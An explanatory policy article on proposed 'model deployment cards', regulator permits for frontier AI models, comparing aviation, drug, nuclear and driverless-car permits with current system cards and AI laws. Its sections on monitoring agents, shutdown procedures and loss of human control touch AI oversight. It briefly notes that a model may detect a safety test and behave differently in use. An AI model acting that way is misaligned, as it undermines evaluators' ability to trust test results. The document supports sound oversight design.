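# Model deployment cards: what a regulator's permit for a frontier AI model should contain

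## What is a model deployment card?

A model deployment card is a proposed permit in which a regulator would state how a company may deploy a particular artificial intelligence (AI) model and on what conditions. The law would forbid any other deployment of that model. No regulator appears to issue such a card. The term comes from Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), which Salvador wrote as an undergraduate at Harvard. *Certified Safe* proposes that the United States approve its most capable AI models in roughly the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft. The proposal is about sixty pages long and covers the card's contents in one paragraph.

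The card is part of approval regulation, under which a firm may not sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has approved it on evidence of safety. American drug law took this form after the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid version of a common strep throat medicine in 1937. The company had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. It contained an antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. Salvador argued in 2024 that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, was in a similar position to drugs before that law, because American developers tested their models before release only if they chose to.

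### What the regulator would be approving

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it behaves. To train a model, a developer uses computers to adjust the weights repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Most of this training is pretraining, which uses a large share of the useful text on the internet. A shorter stage, fine-tuning, then adjusts the weights for a narrower purpose, such as acting as a helpful assistant or refusing dangerous requests. The finished weights amount to a single computer file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without having paid to train it. If the developer fine-tunes the model after the tests, its weights change, so it is no longer quite the model that the regulator examined.

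Serving a model means running it for users. Computers in a data centre receive each request and work out the reply, and the weights never leave the data centre. An agent is a model that software has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, so that it can carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. A chatbot and an agent may have the same weights and differ only in the surrounding software, which engineers call scaffolding.

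Model X, a fictional example, is a general-purpose model whose weights fill 2 terabytes, about the capacity of a portable hard drive. Its developer serves it from three data centres, where it handles 100 million conversations a day and runs 10,000 agents at once. A regulator could approve the weights file, the chat service or the agents. Salvador chooses the model itself rather than the systems and applications that people build on it. This keeps the number of cases small, but it suits agents poorly, because the harm an agent can do depends on the tools and accounts it can use as well as on its weights. The card partly makes up for this by fixing the setting in which the model may run.

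### How a model would earn its card

The regulator in Salvador's scheme is a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the US Department of Energy. It would examine only models whose training was due to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The figure comes from a 2023 executive order, and no model had reached it when the proposal appeared. The process has five phases separated by gates, and the company needs the regulator's agreement to pass each gate.

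1. **Ideation.** The company discusses its plans informally and reports how much computing it means to use. Most projects fall below the threshold and leave the process here.
2. **Before training.** The company applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the training timetable, the planned deployment, its safety measures and the security of its data centres. It also predicts how capable the model will be at a series of checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions. A board of agency officials and independent experts checks all this. Control starts this early because a thief can take the weights as soon as training has produced them.
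3. **Training.** The company tests each checkpoint against its predictions. If the model turns out far more capable than forecast, the company must strengthen its safety and security measures, and the board may halt the run.
4. **Compliance showing and finding.** The company carries out the agreed tests and argues from the results that the model meets every requirement. The regulator checks the argument and decides.
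5. **Post-deployment.** The model is in use, and the regulator keeps watch over it. This phase lasts as long as the deployment does and has no gate at its end.

During training the two sides also draw up the certification basis, the list of requirements that this particular model must meet. The term comes from aviation, where the requirements can be very exact. For example, a two-engine airliner that has climbed to 400 feet after take-off must be able to keep climbing at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent. The FAA adds special conditions for designs with unusual features, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. Salvador wants the AI list to be equally specific, to contain only requirements that a test can demonstrate, and to be complete enough that a model which meets them all is ready for release. The examples given are modest. One is a low rate of harmful answers on a standard test of social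 bias. Another, for a model that can browse the web, is reliable compliance with the files that websites use to set limits on where automated visitors may go. The proposal contains no full list, which is a large gap because the card can be no better than the requirements behind it. Salvador writes that a sufficient list would probably be longer than the proposal itself, and that early versions may have to rely on broad principles.

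In the fourth phase, the regulator would have full access to the model. It would repeat a sample of the company's experiments, preferably without announcing which ones, and add private tests of its own. Suppose Model X fails a requirement for agents with open web access. Its developer can fine-tune the model and repeat a large share of the tests, or it can ask for a narrower deployment, such as conversations only, to which the requirement does not apply. Salvador expects that companies may prefer to narrow the deployment. The developer and the regulator can therefore negotiate the scope of the card, which records the uses that the evidence supports.

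### What goes on the card, and what goes in the instructions

On approval the company receives two documents, the card and the instructions for continued safety, and becomes the holder of the card. The card sets out the "strict and obvious conditions" under which the holder may deploy the model, and all other deployment is illegal. Salvador adds that it may also include:

- procedures for detecting an emergency and shutting the model down;
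- requirements for external monitoring;
- rules for oversight by humans or by other AI systems;
- security requirements for the laboratories and data centres that house or serve the model.

Only the authorised conditions are essential to the card, and the four items in the list are things it "may" contain. The proposal includes no sample card or figures. A card for Model X that followed the paragraph exactly could permit conversations through a website from three named data centres and require a shutdown procedure. It would not have to specify how quickly the shutdown must work, who must monitor 100 million conversations a day, or how capable a thief the data centres must keep out.

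The most consequential words in the paragraph make every unlisted use illegal. If a regulator lists only forbidden uses, a company may launch any new product that isn't on the list. Under the card, the developer of Model X would have to ask the regulator before adding agents to a chat service or letting its own engineers use the model, since Salvador counts secret internal use as unsanctioned deployment. However, a narrowly worded card also blocks harmless products until the regulator amends it.

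The instructions for continued safety cover recurring work for as long as the model is deployed. The holder and the regulator must periodically retest the model's capabilities with the best techniques then available, because better scaffolding can make the same weights more capable than they were at approval. The holder must report incidents of harm, and near misses, to a central database. It should also tell the regulator when it plans to fine-tune the model against a newly discovered threat, and the model can normally stay in service while the regulator has a sample of the tests repeated. Inspectors visit the company and its sites, more often where the risk is greater, to check that the holder is complying with the card. If it is not, the regulator may suspend or revoke the certification or impose a fine. Salvador sees no need for regular renewal, so a card would have no expiry date, which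 makes these tests and inspections more important.

Broadly, the card describes how the deployment must be set up, and the instructions describe what the holder and the regulator must keep doing. The division is not strict. External monitoring is ongoing but appears on the card, while incident reporting appears in the instructions.

### The model card and the aircraft certificate

The name recalls the model card, a one- or two-page record to accompany a trained model, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They were responding to failures such as commercial face-recognition software that made far more errors on darker-skinned women, a flaw discovered only after the software was in use. Their card has nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results broken down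 by group, ethical considerations, and caveats. The intended-use section also lists out-of-scope uses, an idea they took from warning labels on food and toys. Their example card for a smile detector warns that it is not suitable for detecting emotion, but a customer who used it for that purpose would break no rule.

A second example shows why a permit would have to name an exact version of a model. It covers two versions of a program that scores online comments for toxicity, both with the same product name. The first performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while the later one treated different groups much more evenly.

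Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and they doubted that the format could soon be standardised strictly enough to prevent misleading results. Later practice supported their doubts. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, found that many developers had voluntarily adopted such documents but filled them in very differently. Meta's card for LLaMA gave the percentage of training data from each source, while its card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. The regulator would write a deployment card, though the developer would still supply most of the evidence.

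That part of the scheme comes from aviation. The FAA approves each new aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Type certificate* section, the certificate includes the design, the operating limitations, a data sheet, the regulations against which the FAA recorded compliance, and any other conditions. Under *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, in the code's online edition (the eCFR), the applicant must show that the aircraft meets the rules in force on the day of application, along with any special conditions. For most aircraft, the FAA must also find that nothing makes the design unsafe for the category the applicant has requested. The FAA can also approve aircraft for particular jobs, such as spraying crops or fighting fires, in a restricted category with limitations that suit the job.

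The analogy is weakest where a product is new. When the FAA writes special conditions for an unusual feature, those conditions must provide a level of safety equivalent to the one its existing rules establish. A first regulator of AI models would have no established level to match, so it would have to set one before it could write a card.

Approval in aviation also brings continuing duties, which the FAA's *Continued Operational Safety* page summarises. A certificate holder must report failures, malfunctions and defects. Under the eCFR, it has 24 hours to report certain serious ones, including engine failures and some fires, after determining that one has occurred. The eCFR's *Instructions for continued airworthiness* rule also requires the holder to give each aircraft's owner a full set of maintenance instructions. Salvador's instructions for continued safety derive from these, but the regulator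 drafts them and the holder must follow them all. In aviation, the manufacturer supplies the instructions, and only the airworthiness limitations section is FAA-approved and mandatory, according to a letter from FAA lawyers. The change makes sense for a company like the developer of Model X, which keeps the weights in its own data centres and sells access to them, whereas an aircraft maker hands its product over to an airline that must then maintain it.

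### Documents that are easy to confuse with the card

Like a model card, a system card is a developer's own description, but it covers a whole AI system, which may combine several models with other software. NTIA notes that supporters of system cards want them to account for the setting in which people use the system. For Model X, a system card could describe the filters on the chat service and the tools the agents can use, but it would not give anyone permission to run the service or the agents.

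*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which it will run. The developer usually writes it, an independent party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator uses it to decide. In the paper's illustrative sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million. The sketch holds only within a stated scope, which includes who can access the model, what safeguards are running, and how much improvement the developer has allowed for. The developer must prepare a new case for anything outside that scope. A safety case for Model X that covered only conversations would therefore give a regulator no grounds for authorising 10,000 agents. Buhl and colleagues also note a long-standing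 criticism of safety cases in other industries, that they can create false assurance because a good one is very hard to write or review.

A company licence applies to the developer. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one in 2023, and Salvador reports that it would have depended on the company's programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. A regulator that used both company licences and deployment cards could withdraw the card for Model X and still let the developer offer its other models.

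| Document | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model deployment card (proposed) | The regulator | The holder, for one model | Suspension or loss of the certification, or a fine |
| Model card | The developer | Nobody | Nothing under the card itself |
| System card | The developer | Nobody | Nothing under the card itself |
| Safety case | The developer, for a reviewer and a decision-maker | Nobody, unless a regulator makes its terms a condition | The argument lapses and the developer must prepare a new one |
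| Company licence (proposed) | The regulator | The company as a developer | Whatever penalty the licensing law sets |

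## What do permits in other industries contain, and do they work?

Salvador's scheme does not specify the card's fields or figures, but regulators in other industries have long written comparable documents. Aircraft designs have data sheets, prescription drugs have labels, nuclear reactors have technical specifications, and driverless cars in California have deployment permits. All four state how a company or its customers may use a product. They differ in whom they bind and in what must happen when someone breaks a limit, and whoever writes a card would need to settle both before choosing any numbers.

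The evidence that these documents work is uneven. Researchers have measured the effects of drug labels many times, often with disappointing results. For aircraft, reactors and driverless cars, the evidence comes mostly from accident records, which cannot separate the effect of a permit from the effects of good engineering, training or inspection.

### Aircraft data sheets

The FAA issues a data sheet with each type certificate. The FAA's *Type Certificate Data Sheet No. A20WE* (2016) covers the Boeing 747 and "prescribes conditions and limitations" under which the aircraft meets the airworthiness rules. It names Boeing as the holder and lists each variant's approval date, aircraft category, permitted engines, fuel, engine limits, airspeed limits and centre-of-gravity range. For the 747-100, which the FAA approved in December 1969, the airspeed entry begins "VMO/MMO 375/0.92 (KEAS)", which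 means that the crew may not normally exceed 375 knots or 92 per cent of the speed of sound. The fuel entry only refers to a numbered note, and other airspeed limits are in the approved flight manual.

The European regulator's data sheet for the Airbus A380 is 19 pages long and in its 16th issue (EASA, 2023). It has separate fields for special conditions, exemptions and rules that Airbus met by equivalent means, so a reader can see where the aircraft departs from the standard requirements. A deployment card could use the same fields to show a regulator's exceptions.

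Two FAA orders seem to contradict each other on whether a data sheet is legally binding. *Type Certificate Data Sheet (TCDS) Notes* (2015) tells the engineers who write the sheets that "the entire TCDS, including the notes section, is regulatory". *Applicability and Enforcement of Manufacturer's Data* (2019), which is for safety inspectors, says that any language on the sheet "by itself, is not regulatory and is simply not enforceable".

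The orders mostly concern different stages of an aircraft's life. A new aircraft must match its type certificate, including the data sheet, before the FAA will certify it as fit to fly. After that, a separate rule has to make each limit binding on the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. For operating limitations, that rule is section 91.9 of the federal aviation regulations, which forbids anyone to operate an aircraft outside the limitations in its flight manual, markings and placards. The FAA says the data sheet's requirement to comply with those limitations would not be enforceable without section 91.9. Salvador's ban on deployment outside the card would likewise have to be written into the law as well as on the card.

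Under the 2019 order, the FAA does not treat words such as "shall" and "must" that manufacturers put into the notes as binding on their own, because it cannot hand its rule-making power to a company and because federal law requires public notice and comment before a new rule. The same problem would arise if a card told the developer of Model X to follow the current version of its own safety policy, since the developer could then change a legal duty by editing a web page. The card should cite a fixed version instead.

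The 2015 order is a useful guide to drafting. Engineers must mark the data in each new or revised note as critical, recommended, acceptable or reference. They must cite a manual by its number or title, and they should leave out marketing and general reminders of the law. The FAA gives an example of a faulty note, which requires owners to maintain a helicopter according to one named manual even though the regulations also allow other acceptable methods. Anyone who follows the order and suspects a faulty note can ask for a correction, and the responsible office has 90 days to reply.

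Some of the A380's special conditions, the extra rules for its unusual features, specify exact tests. Manufacturers had previously tested escape slides in extreme cold and in a 25-knot wind, but separately. Half of the A380's escape systems sit in unpressurised compartments that become extremely cold on every flight, so a failure caused by cold and wind together would have been much more serious. The FAA (2006) therefore required Airbus to show that the slides worked after the cold of a long flight and in a 25-knot wind from the worst angle. The conditions also require emergency lighting of at least 0.05 foot-candles on every tread of the stairs between the two decks, and they required Airbus to check the handrails with both small women and large men.

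The slides suggest that if AI agents will face several difficulties at once in use, such as a long unattended task and a web page written to mislead them, the regulator should ask for a test that combines those difficulties.

Aviation is less helpful on security. When Airbus applied in 2021 to connect the A380's previously isolated networks to outside sources such as the internet, the FAA (2022) required protection "from access by unauthorized sources external to the airplane". Airbus also had to assess the threats and give airlines procedures for maintaining the safeguards. The condition doesn't specify the strength of the attacker or a test the design must pass, so two inspectors could easily disagree about whether a data centre met a condition worded like this.

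Aviation also links permission to performance in service. A twin-engine airliner crossing an ocean may be hours from an airport when an engine fails, so the FAA approves such flights for a maximum diversion time. Under the eCFR, manufacturers must give airlines the service information they need to keep the worldwide rate of in-flight engine shutdowns below a ceiling. For diversions of up to 120 minutes, the ceiling is initially one shutdown in 20,000 engine-hours. It is one in 50,000 for 180 minutes and, with one regional exception, one in 100,000 beyond that. Manufacturers normally report the rate every month.

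A card for Model X could limit its agents to a few low-risk tools at first and allow more as their record improved. But the regulator would need to track a type of failure that is as easy to count as an engine shutdown, and many agent errors go unnoticed.

Flying is very safe, but certification is only part of the reason. Salvador noted in *Certified Safe* in 2024 that American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The American figure also omits the 2018 and 2019 crashes of FAA-certified Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about a flight-control system that contributed to both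 crashes. As a result, manuals and training material for American airlines left the system out. An AI regulator would depend at least as heavily on what a developer chose to disclose.

The analogy fails in two other ways. Engineers can derive many aircraft limits from well-tested physics, but no comparable theory predicts how a model will respond to an unfamiliar request. Aircraft certification can also take years, while AI companies often replace their leading models within months. The FAA gave Airbus seven years to certify the A380, instead of the usual five.

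### Drug labels

The label of an American prescription drug is a long document for doctors and pharmacists, with numbered sections in a fixed order. It begins with indications, the uses that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved. The next sections cover the dosage, the drug's available forms, and its contraindications, which are situations in which nobody should take the drug because the risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. The remaining sections cover warnings, adverse reactions, interactions with other drugs, use in particular groups such as pregnant women, overdose, clinical studies, storage, and advice for patients.

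The most serious hazards appear in a boxed warning at the top of a drug's label. The one for sertraline, a common antidepressant, warns that antidepressants "increased the risk of suicidal thoughts and behaviors in pediatric and young adult patients".

A manufacturer may not promote a drug for uses that are not on its label. In 2012, GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to federal charges and paid $3 billion in a settlement that covered, among other things, its promotion of the antidepressant Paxil for children, a use the FDA had never approved. Doctors, however, may lawfully prescribe a drug for a purpose that is not on the label, which is called off-label use.

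Off-label use is common. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) used a national survey of American doctors to estimate that 21 per cent of the use of 160 drugs in 2001 was off-label, and that 73 per cent of this off-label use had little or no scientific support. Some off-label prescribing is good medicine, particularly for children and for rare diseases, where a company may never have applied for approval.

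The risk of off-label prescribing depends on the evidence for the use. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues, 2016) followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec through their electronic health records. About 12 per cent of new prescriptions were off-label, and their rate of adverse events was 44 per cent higher than that of approved uses, after adjustment for differences between patients. Off-label uses with strong scientific support were about as safe as approved ones. The study was observational, so sicker patients may account for some of the difference, but it suggests that a list of approved uses should follow the evidence closely.

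Boxed warnings change what doctors do, but not always as the regulator intended. The FDA ordered one for antidepressants in 2004, after trials in which about 4 per cent of young patients on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent on a placebo. It wanted doctors to monitor these patients more closely. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage*, compared trends before and after the warnings in 11 American health plans. By the second year, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31 per cent below the earlier trend. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a proxy for suicide attempts, were 22 per cent above it, while completed suicides did not change. Critics objected that such poisonings are a poor proxy. News coverage may also have frightened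 patients as much as the label did.

A more recent review by Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, was more critical. It included only the 11 studies with the strongest designs, and found declines in depression diagnoses and treatment after the warnings, with no sign of the benefits the FDA had hoped for. Some of the reviewers had also worked on the 2014 study, so the review is not fully independent of it. Still, it shows that when a regulator discourages a use, it should measure what people do instead. If a card stopped Model X from discussing medication, some users might turn to a worse source.

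The FDA can require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for drugs with especially serious risks, under a 2007 law. A REMS may require the manufacturer to train doctors, supply the drug only through certified pharmacies, or enrol every patient in a register. These obligations fall on the manufacturer and affect doctors indirectly, by controlling the drug's supply.

The inspector general of the US health department reviewed the programmes in *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies Improve Drug Safety* (2013). The FDA had judged that only 7 of the 49 programmes reviewed met all their goals. Nearly half of the manufacturers' assessments lacked information that the FDA had asked for, and the agency had no power to penalise manufacturers for leaving it out. The FDA often had too little data to tell whether a programme worked, so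 the other 42 may still have protected patients.

Evaluations of single programmes are not much more encouraging:

- Isotretinoin, an acne drug, causes severe birth defects. Shin, Cheetham and colleagues (2011) studied nearly 10,000 courses of treatment in a large California health system, in *The impact of the iPLEDGE program on isotretinoin fetal exposure in an integrated health care system*. There were 3.11 exposed pregnancies per 1,000 courses under an earlier, looser programme and 2.67 under the strict one, a difference that could be due to chance.
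- Fast-acting fentanyl can kill patients whose bodies are not used to opioids. Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy for Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl Products*, found that roughly 35 to 55 per cent of patients who received it were not, although the programme existed largely to prevent this. The FDA later required doctors to document each patient's tolerance.

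A card can list approved uses as a drug label does, but it need not rely on the user's judgement as the label does. A drug company never sees the prescription, whereas the developer of Model X handles every request on its own computers and can refuse to run a service that the card does not cover. The developer's position is closer to a drug company's when another business builds a product on Model X, because that business knows its users and the developer may not. It is closer still when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it then loses control of how anyone uses them. Given the REMS record, the card should also specify how success will be measured and what data the holder must supply, and it should make missing data a breach in itself.

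### Nuclear technical specifications

A reactor's technical specifications are the best precedent for the operative part of a card, because they bind the operator and state what it must do when a limit is not met. The operator proposes them from its safety analysis. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), they become an attachment to the operating licence once it approves them, so breaking them breaches the licence. The licence has a fixed term of no more than 40 years under the Code of Federal Regulations (2016). One research reactor's specifications, published by the NRC, describe their contents as operating limits that protect staff, the public and the environment.

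The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications* section requires five kinds of entry for an operating reactor:

- safety limits on important variables such as pressure, and the settings at which automatic protection must act before the reactor reaches them;
- limiting conditions for operation, which are the lowest levels of equipment capability or performance at which the reactor may safely run;
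- surveillance requirements, meaning the tests, calibrations and inspections that confirm the reactor is within its limits;
- design features, such as materials and layout, that would significantly affect safety if someone altered them;
- administrative controls, which cover management, procedures, records, audits and reports.

If the reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down, notify the NRC and find the cause. The operator must not resume operation until the NRC authorizes it. If a limiting condition is not met, the operator must either shut the reactor down or take a remedial action that the specifications allow. Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the newer set of reactor licensing rules, also gives operators this choice.

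In the NRC's standard format, each limiting condition has a table with columns for the condition, the required action and the completion time. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* illustrates this with emergency diesel generators, which supply power if the grid fails. A reactor with two working generators might run indefinitely. It might have to stop after seven days with only one, and within 12 hours with none. The surveillance requirements set how often the operator must test the equipment and what counts as a pass.

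Rules of this kind would suit Model X. Suppose its card required two independent systems to monitor the agents. If one failed, the developer might have to repair it within four hours or stop launching new agent tasks. If both failed, the developer might have to halt all 10,000 agents within minutes, while ordinary conversations continued. These times are illustrative. With this format, the regulator settles the response in advance, so nobody has to negotiate it during an emergency.

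The NRC takes its numbers from the safety analysis. If the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the NRC imposes that figure as the limit. In the same way, each assumption in a developer's safety case could become a condition on the card. If the case for Model X assumed that no more than 10,000 agents would run at once, the card would set that number as the limit, and the developer would need a new analysis to raise it.

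A permit that turned every assumption into a condition could become unmanageably long. Reactor specifications had this problem, and in 1995 the NRC wrote four criteria for limiting conditions into its rules. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an item needs one if it meets any of these tests:

1. It is an instrument that detects serious deterioration in the boundary holding the reactor's coolant.
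2. It is a starting assumption in the analysis of an accident that threatens a barrier against radioactive release.
3. It is part of the main equipment for controlling such an accident.
4. Experience or a risk calculation has shown that it matters to public safety.

An AI regulator could adapt all four with little change. The operator must also submit a summary of the reasons for its proposed specifications. The summary is not part of the binding text, so the permit stays short and the reasons are still available. For old licences with no designated specifications, the whole safety analysis report counts as the specifications. A similar default would discourage a developer from leaving awkward points off the card.

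Even a precise limit fails if nobody can tell when a plant has crossed it. The specifications for the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio allowed no leakage through the boundary that contains the coolant. In March 2002 workers found that leaking coolant had corroded a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining. The leak had gone on for years but was too small for the plant's routine measurements to identify. The NRC later fined the operator more than $5 million. Every limit on a deployment card therefore needs a test that can detect a breach.

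The main weakness of the analogy is that AI models have no equivalent of pressure, which engineers can relate to the strength of a vessel. A safety test score is only an indirect sign of how a model will behave, and a model that detects the test may behave differently in use. The firmest limits on a card would therefore cover things the holder can count or time, such as the number of agents, the tools they can reach, the share of their actions that a monitor checks, and the time needed to stop them. Another weakness is that a reactor stays in one place, while a stolen copy of Model X's weights could still be run elsewhere after its three data centres were shut down.

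### Driverless car permits

A permit for a driverless car covers software that acts in public without a human at the controls, so it is the closest of the four to a permit for AI agents. Its central entry is the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is designed to drive. These typically include the area, road types, speed, time of day and weather.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave two companies their first permits for commercial service in September 2021. Cruise, owned by General Motors, could run cars without drivers in designated parts of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at up to 30 miles per hour, including in light rain and fog. Waymo, a sister company of Google, could go up to 65 miles per hour over a wider area, but only with a safety driver on board. The permits differed because each reflected what that company's system could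 do.

State law forbids companies to deploy such cars on public roads without a permit. Under the rules that applied to Cruise, the manufacturer also had to certify that its cars could not drive themselves outside the approved domain, which made the condition part of the design as well as a legal duty. The equivalent for Model X would be to give its agents no credentials for a forbidden tool, which is safer than instructing them not to use it.

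The Cruise case shows how quickly a regulator can act on such a permit, and what the permit can miss. In August 2023 a second state agency, the Public Utilities Commission, let Cruise carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at all hours. About a week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV had the company halve its fleet. On 2 October a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and stopped. It then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

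The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had not shown it the footage of the dragging. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection but had not pointed out what it showed. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given the national road safety regulator a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

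The suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads within a day and left Waymo's running, which is a good argument for issuing a separate permit to each company. It is weaker evidence that permits prevent harm, because the DMV acted three weeks after the injury. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Waymo employees, found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Waymo's driverless cars than in human driving. Many of those miles were in Arizona, which asked for much less before allowing driverless cars, so the result is evidence of how safe Waymo's cars are rather than of whether California's permits work.

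An operational design domain is also harder to define for a general-purpose model than for a car, which can detect heavy rain or the edge of a map. Model X often cannot distinguish a doctor's question about a toxin from a poisoner's, and a user can describe a forbidden task as a permitted one. Limits on tools, accounts and customers are easier to enforce than limits on subject matter.

Even well-chosen limits on where and when the car could drive would not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. The car was on an approved street at an approved hour, and the worst of the harm came from what it did after the first impact. A card for agents would also need to cover what an agent does after an unexpected result, for example by requiring it to stop and alert a person instead of trying to fix the problem.

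## What do current AI documents and laws already cover?

In each of those four industries, a public authority issues or approves the document. As of December 2026, AI developers write almost all the documents that resemble a deployment card. Companies publish long system cards. The European Union (EU) and California require reports on the most capable models, and New York will do so from January 2027. China requires companies to file a public chatbot with a regulator before launching it. Together, these documents cover most of the card's subjects. But none is a regulator's statement of where and how widely a particular model may run, and only the Chinese filing works as a permission.

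### What the companies publish

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) covers one model under two names. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can protect people or harm them. Mythos has a different level of safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic at first offered the previous Mythos only to selected partners, while subscribers and programmers could buy the previous Fable. A regulator that approved only the weights would have approved both products, so a card for such a model has to name the safeguards and the customers as well as the weights.

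Some of Anthropic's terms for Fable 5 would fit on a deployment card with little change. The blogger thezvi described several in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic took measures to stop rivals from using the model for research that could help them train a frontier model, and it passed a broad range of biology questions to an older model.

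However, Anthropic sets these terms and can revise its account of them on its own. It published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Two days later it corrected some mislabelled charts and noted that the original text had described the initial version of its safeguards on frontier AI development. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and within a week added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Both companies logged their changes, which is good practice. Aircraft data sheets also go through many versions, but the regulator publishes each one.

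A system card also serves a different purpose from a permit. OpenAI's summary of Astra's safety results reports that the model responds more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, without refusing more harmless ones. This comparison helps a customer choose between the two, but a regulator would need to know whether either model meets a fixed requirement.

Anthropic's equivalent of a deployment card is spread across several documents. The June system card is 319 pages long by thezvi's count. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's rules for managing severe risks, provides for separate risk reports and outside review of them. An earlier Anthropic risk report has appendices on how the company monitors its staff's use of its coding tool and, in about two pages, how it protects model weights. No regulator sets the format of a system card,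 so each developer decides whether to describe an emergency shutdown or a data centre's defences.

### The European Union

The EU comes closest to requiring the contents of a deployment card. Since August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU. The duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if it was trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of Salvador's threshold.

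The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

Under the safety chapter, the developer sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the Commission's AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model. The report describes the model and its expected use, and explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, including those from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over the model.

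For someone writing a card, the Code's most useful requirement is that the developer state the foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would no longer hold. For Model X, one such condition might be that its agents gain access to customers' bank accounts. A nuclear regulator would make the absence of that access a condition of the licence. Under the Code, it remains an assumption in the developer's own argument, although the developer must update the report before releasing a change that seriously undermines that argument.

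The Code treats security in a similar way. The developer must state which attackers its protection is meant to stop, and these must include insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. Beyond that minimum, the developer chooses which others to include. After release, the developer must monitor the model and give independent evaluators access.

A developer can release the model without waiting for the AI Office to approve the report or respond to it, so this process is not a permit application. The Commission's main powers apply after release. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce demands for information, test a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

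Article 93 of the EU AI Act could produce something close to a deployment card. If a developer offers measures to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make them binding through a formal decision that applies to that company's model. But the decision would come out of a dispute, so it would probably cover only the measures needed to settle that dispute rather than the whole deployment.

### California and New York

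California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same figure Salvador uses, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A threshold based on computing misses a capable model if its developer has found a way to train it with fewer operations.

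A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report, which can be a system card, lists the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use, summarises the developer's risk assessments, and describes the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

Under SB 53, the state does not choose the model's uses or restrictions. If the developer of Model X increased the number of agents from 10,000 to 20,000 without modifying the model, the law would not require a new transparency report. The developer's framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, but the law does not specify a level of protection.

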